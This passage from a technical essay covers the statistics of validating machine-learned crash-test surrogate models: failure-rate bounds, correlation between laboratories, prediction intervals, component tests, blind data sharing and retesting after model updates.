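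The limit also has to allow for scatter in the tests. Suppose survival space varies between crashes of identical cars with a standard deviation of 8 mm. A surrogate that predicted the average perfectly would still appear to overstate the space by more than 20 mm in about 0.6% of crashes. Its chance of avoiding this in all 299 crashes would be only about 16%. Organisers should measure the scatter with repeated tests before they fix the limit, and widen the limit or run more tests if the scatter is large.

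Validation should report scores by region and by laboratory alongside the overall result, and plot predictions against measurements over the whole range. Riley and colleagues illustrate the value of such a plot with a model of the risk of death after a heart attack. Its predictions agreed well with actual deaths for risks up to 15%, but it overestimated risks above 20%. Averaging patients in ten groups would have hidden much of that error. A crash surrogate could likewise be accurate for mild crashes and wrong for severe ones.

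Validation would need to score the solver on the same tests as the surrogate. The organisers of the heat-flux benchmark also scored the conventional lookup table. The best learned models were less accurate on wide tubes than on familiar ones, but they still had about half the table's error. An engineer who saw only the drop in accuracy might have gone back to the table, which was less accurate.

The comparison is fair only if nobody has tuned the settings to favour one method. The rod-bundle researchers had to choose a coefficient for how quickly water mixes between neighbouring channels, and in one example changing it altered the predicted safety margin by more than 45%. The recommended value came from minimising the errors of one formula, so they used a relationship derived from experiments instead.

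With both scores, the study could tell the three views apart:

| Result against physical tests | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Solver and surrogate both stay within the limits | A close match with a good solver is enough for this use |
| Solver stays within the limits, surrogate fails at folds or in severe crashes | An average score against the solver hides dangerous errors |
| Both fail on the same cases | The solver is at fault, and more solver runs would not improve the surrogate |
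| Surrogate passes at some laboratories and fails at others | Each new user needs a local check |

### How many cases

If the true failure rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. For a failure rate of 1% and 299 cases, this is just under 5%. An engineer therefore needs at least 299 cases without a failure to say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. With one failure in 299 cases, the 95% upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

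Good surrogates can also fail this test. One that fails in 0.5% of cases, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a failure. For a 90% chance, a surrogate must fail no more than about once in 2,800 cases. A developer who expects a few failures should plan a larger study that allows for them.

The limit also applies only to the mix of cases tested. If 15 of the 300 crashes are severe and the surrogate passes them all, its failure rate in severe crashes could still be as high as 18%. With 150 severe crashes and no failures, the limit is 2%.

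### Cases from one laboratory are not independent

Tests at one laboratory share a rig, a team and often a type of car, so their results tend to resemble one another. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, $\rho$, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between sites. With $m$ cases at each site, $n$ cases carry about as much information as

$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$

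independent ones. Take 300 cases from five sites, 60 at each, with a correlation of 0.05. The divisor is 1 + 59 × 0.05 = 3.95, so the 300 cases count as about 76. If none of them is a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3.9%. The table shows other ways to arrange the tests, again with no failures and the same correlation.

| Sites | Cases per site | Total cases | Equivalent independent cases | Upper limit on failure rate |
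|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 300 | 76 | 3.9% |
| 5 | 600 | 3,000 | 97 | 3.0% |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 207 | 1.4% |
| 30 | 19 | 570 | 300 | 1.0% |

Running ten times as many tests at the same five laboratories hardly helps, because at this correlation tests from five sites can never count as more than 100 independent cases. Spreading the original 300 tests over 30 laboratories helps much more.

The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. At 0.20, the 300 cases from five sites would count as only 23 independent cases, and the limit would be 12%. If no case fails, the organisers can't estimate the correlation from the pass/fail results, because they are all the same. They would have to estimate it from the size of the errors in millimetres, and a handful of sites would give only a rough estimate.

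### Why three laboratories say little about a fourth

A car maker deciding whether to rely on a surrogate wants to know how accurate it will be at a new site, which may differ from the average of the sites already tested. Suppose three laboratories each run many tests and find that the surrogate overstates survival space by 6, 10 and 14 mm on average. The mean of these errors is 10 mm, their standard deviation is 4 mm, and all three are below the 20 mm limit.

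The range in which a new site's average should fall with 95% probability is a prediction interval. Guddat, Grouven and colleagues (2012), in *A note on the graphical presentation of prediction intervals in random-effects meta-analyses*, recommend it for showing how much results differ between medical studies. If site averages are normally distributed, it is

$\bar x \pm t \, s \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{k}}$

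where $\bar x$ is the mean over $k$ sites, $s$ is the standard deviation between them, and $t$ is a multiplier that grows when there are few sites. For three sites $t$ is 4.30, so the interval is 10 ± 4.30 × 4 × 1.155, or about −10 to +30 mm. A fourth laboratory could find that the surrogate is conservative or that it overstates the space by half as much again as the limit allows.

The interval is this wide because three sites give a poor estimate of spread. An observed standard deviation of 4 mm is compatible with a true value from 2 to 25 mm. The next table assumes that the mean and standard deviation stay the same as more sites join.

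| Sites tested | 95% prediction interval for a new site | Chance that its average exceeds 20 mm | Chance that it is worse than every earlier site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −10 to 30 mm | 8% | 25% |
| 5 | −2 to 22 mm | 4% | 17% |
| 10 | 1 to 19 mm | 2% | 9% |
| 30 | 2 to 18 mm | 1% | 3% |

The third column follows a suggestion by Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, to report the expected share of comparable settings with benefit or harm as well as the prediction interval. The last column needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, because if the sites are interchangeable, each of four is equally likely to be the worst.

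Validation at many sites may still leave a wide prediction interval if the sites really differ. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicts the risk of dying in hospital from COVID-19. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries and found, on average, 0.65 deaths for every death the model predicted. For a new group of patients, the prediction interval ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so the model might greatly overstate the risk at one hospital and understate it by nearly half at another. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no model is ever validated once and for all and recommend a local study before each new use.

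Some of that variation is specific to medicine, since patients vary more than steel does. But laboratories and car families vary too, and nobody has published figures showing how much.

### Cost and component tests

Crash tests destroy cars, and 300 tests would cost about $9 million at the $30,000 per test that Toyota quoted in 2010. That is a lot for one study, but 300 is less than a fifth of the number of tests that Toyota said it ran in a year. If several car makers shared the cost, it would be modest compared with what they already spend on crash testing.

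Engineers could also test components, such as a sill and pillar on a rig, and use whole cars for fewer checks. Component tests make severe cases affordable, but a model that is accurate on a component may not be accurate on the assembly. The heat-flux models are a good test of this, because a heated tube is a simplified version of a channel in a rod bundle. The rod-bundle researchers trained six models on tube data only, froze them, and compared them with 4,863 bundle measurements. These are the median errors of four of the models and of the lookup table. The tube errors for the learned models are averages over 20 training runs.

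| Method | Tubes | Rod bundles |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 11.9% | 23.5% |
| Table with learned correction, using heated length | 5.1% | 21.8% |
| Table with learned correction, without heated length | 6.9% | 15.5% |
| Learned model alone, using heated length | 5.4% | 18.3% |
| Learned model alone, without heated length | 7.6% | 20.2% |

The six models' median errors rose from 5–8% on tubes to 15–29% on bundles. The most accurate model on tubes came fifth on bundles, and the most accurate on bundles had been fourth on tubes. Most of the models still beat the lookup table, and all the methods tended to predict too low, which is the safe direction.

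Part of the trouble was that "diameter" meant different things for tubes and bundles. A tube's diameter is the width of the pipe, but engineers calculate a bundle's equivalent diameter from the shape of the gap between the rods. In a third of the bundle cases, it was larger than the diameter of any tube in the training data. Similarly, a sill clamped to a rig differs from one welded into a car because the rig determines how stiffly its ends are held. So although component tests are useful for finding a surrogate's faults and covering severe loads, a developer needs some whole-car tests to show that the accuracy carries over.

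### Shared blind data

Car makers already own thousands of crash results that no surrogate developer has seen. An independent body could hold a selection of them, run each developer's frozen surrogate on the tested designs, and publish only the prediction errors. This would be much cheaper than new tests, and car makers could keep their designs secret. The heat-flux benchmark used existing measurements in much the same way.

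The hidden data must be measurements, unlike the simulated flows over wing sections in the contest described in *ML4CFD Competition* (Yagoubi, Danan and colleagues, 2025). Most old crash tests use the standard speeds and positions, so new tests would still have to cover the severe end of the range.

### Injuries that nobody may cause

No laboratory can injure volunteers to check a brain-strain surrogate, but a two-part study could partly fill this gap. One part would compare blind predictions with harmless head rotations in living people, using scans from an institution that had no part in building the model. The other would use new cadaver impacts at injurious severity, with some markers near the surface of the brain, where existing tests have none.

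If the surrogate passed both, the evidence would support its strain predictions at the marker locations. It would not validate the strain threshold for injury, because concussion can't be observed in dead tissue. A helmet maker could then reasonably use the surrogate to compare liners, but not to claim that a liner keeps the risk of concussion below a given figure.

For car structures, real accidents offer severe cases of the kind that matter in practice, without the need to stage them. Investigators could measure the remaining space in wrecked cars, take the impact speeds from the cars' recorders, and ask for a blind prediction of that space. The speed, the angle and the object struck would be less certain than in a laboratory, so such cases could reveal large errors but not small ones.

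### Retesting after an update

Developers retrain surrogates faster than organisers can run validation studies. The heat-flux benchmark began in November 2023, took submissions until August 2024 and produced preliminary results in November 2024, but its organisers were still preparing the full report in September 2025. A crash surrogate might go through several versions in that time. The National Academies committee warns that small changes to training data or model parameters can have very large effects on a system's behaviour, so a result for one version may not hold for the next.

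Retesting takes less work than the objection implies, because the measurements remain usable when the model changes. The body holding the blind data can run a new version on all the old crashes in minutes. But the data gradually stop being blind as more versions are tested. A version that fails in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing 299 cases by luck. If the developer submits 20 such versions whose failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Versions of the same network tend to fail on the same cases, so the real figure would be lower, but repeated submissions would still make a lucky pass more likely.

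The organisers could limit the number of submissions, return only a pass or a fail, and add new crashes every year. They could also make the test stricter. To keep the overall chance of a lucky pass at 5% over 20 submissions, each version would need about 597 cases without a failure, twice as many as before.

New tests are most useful where the old and new versions of a surrogate disagree. Because predictions take seconds, a team can run both versions on thousands of designs and crash-test a few of those where the predictions differ most. These tests find errors that the update introduced or removed, but not errors that both versions share.

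An unchanged model can also become less accurate. Van Calster and colleagues describe EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Over ten years in Britain and Ireland, its predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Its ability to rank patients by risk barely changed, so a check on ranking alone would have missed the growing error. Car designs change too, with new steels and heavier batteries. Once engineers use a surrogate to choose designs, they will also tend to favour those whose performance it overestimates. It would be sensible to retest the surrogate after every update and at fixed intervals in between.

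### A role no larger than the evidence

A study that falls short of its target can still justify a smaller role for the surrogate. With 300 cases from five laboratories and no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 4%. That is probably good enough for ranking pole positions if the car maker also crashes cars at a few positions the surrogate did not pick, but not for dropping the physical test.

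The check that follows the surrogate must be able to catch its errors. Suppose 4% of the surrogate's predictions are dangerously wrong, and half of those errors come from the solver it learned from. Running the same solver again can catch at most the other half, so at least 2% of the predictions would be dangerously wrong and undetected, however carefully the engineers run it. Reducing that share requires a crash test or a better solver.
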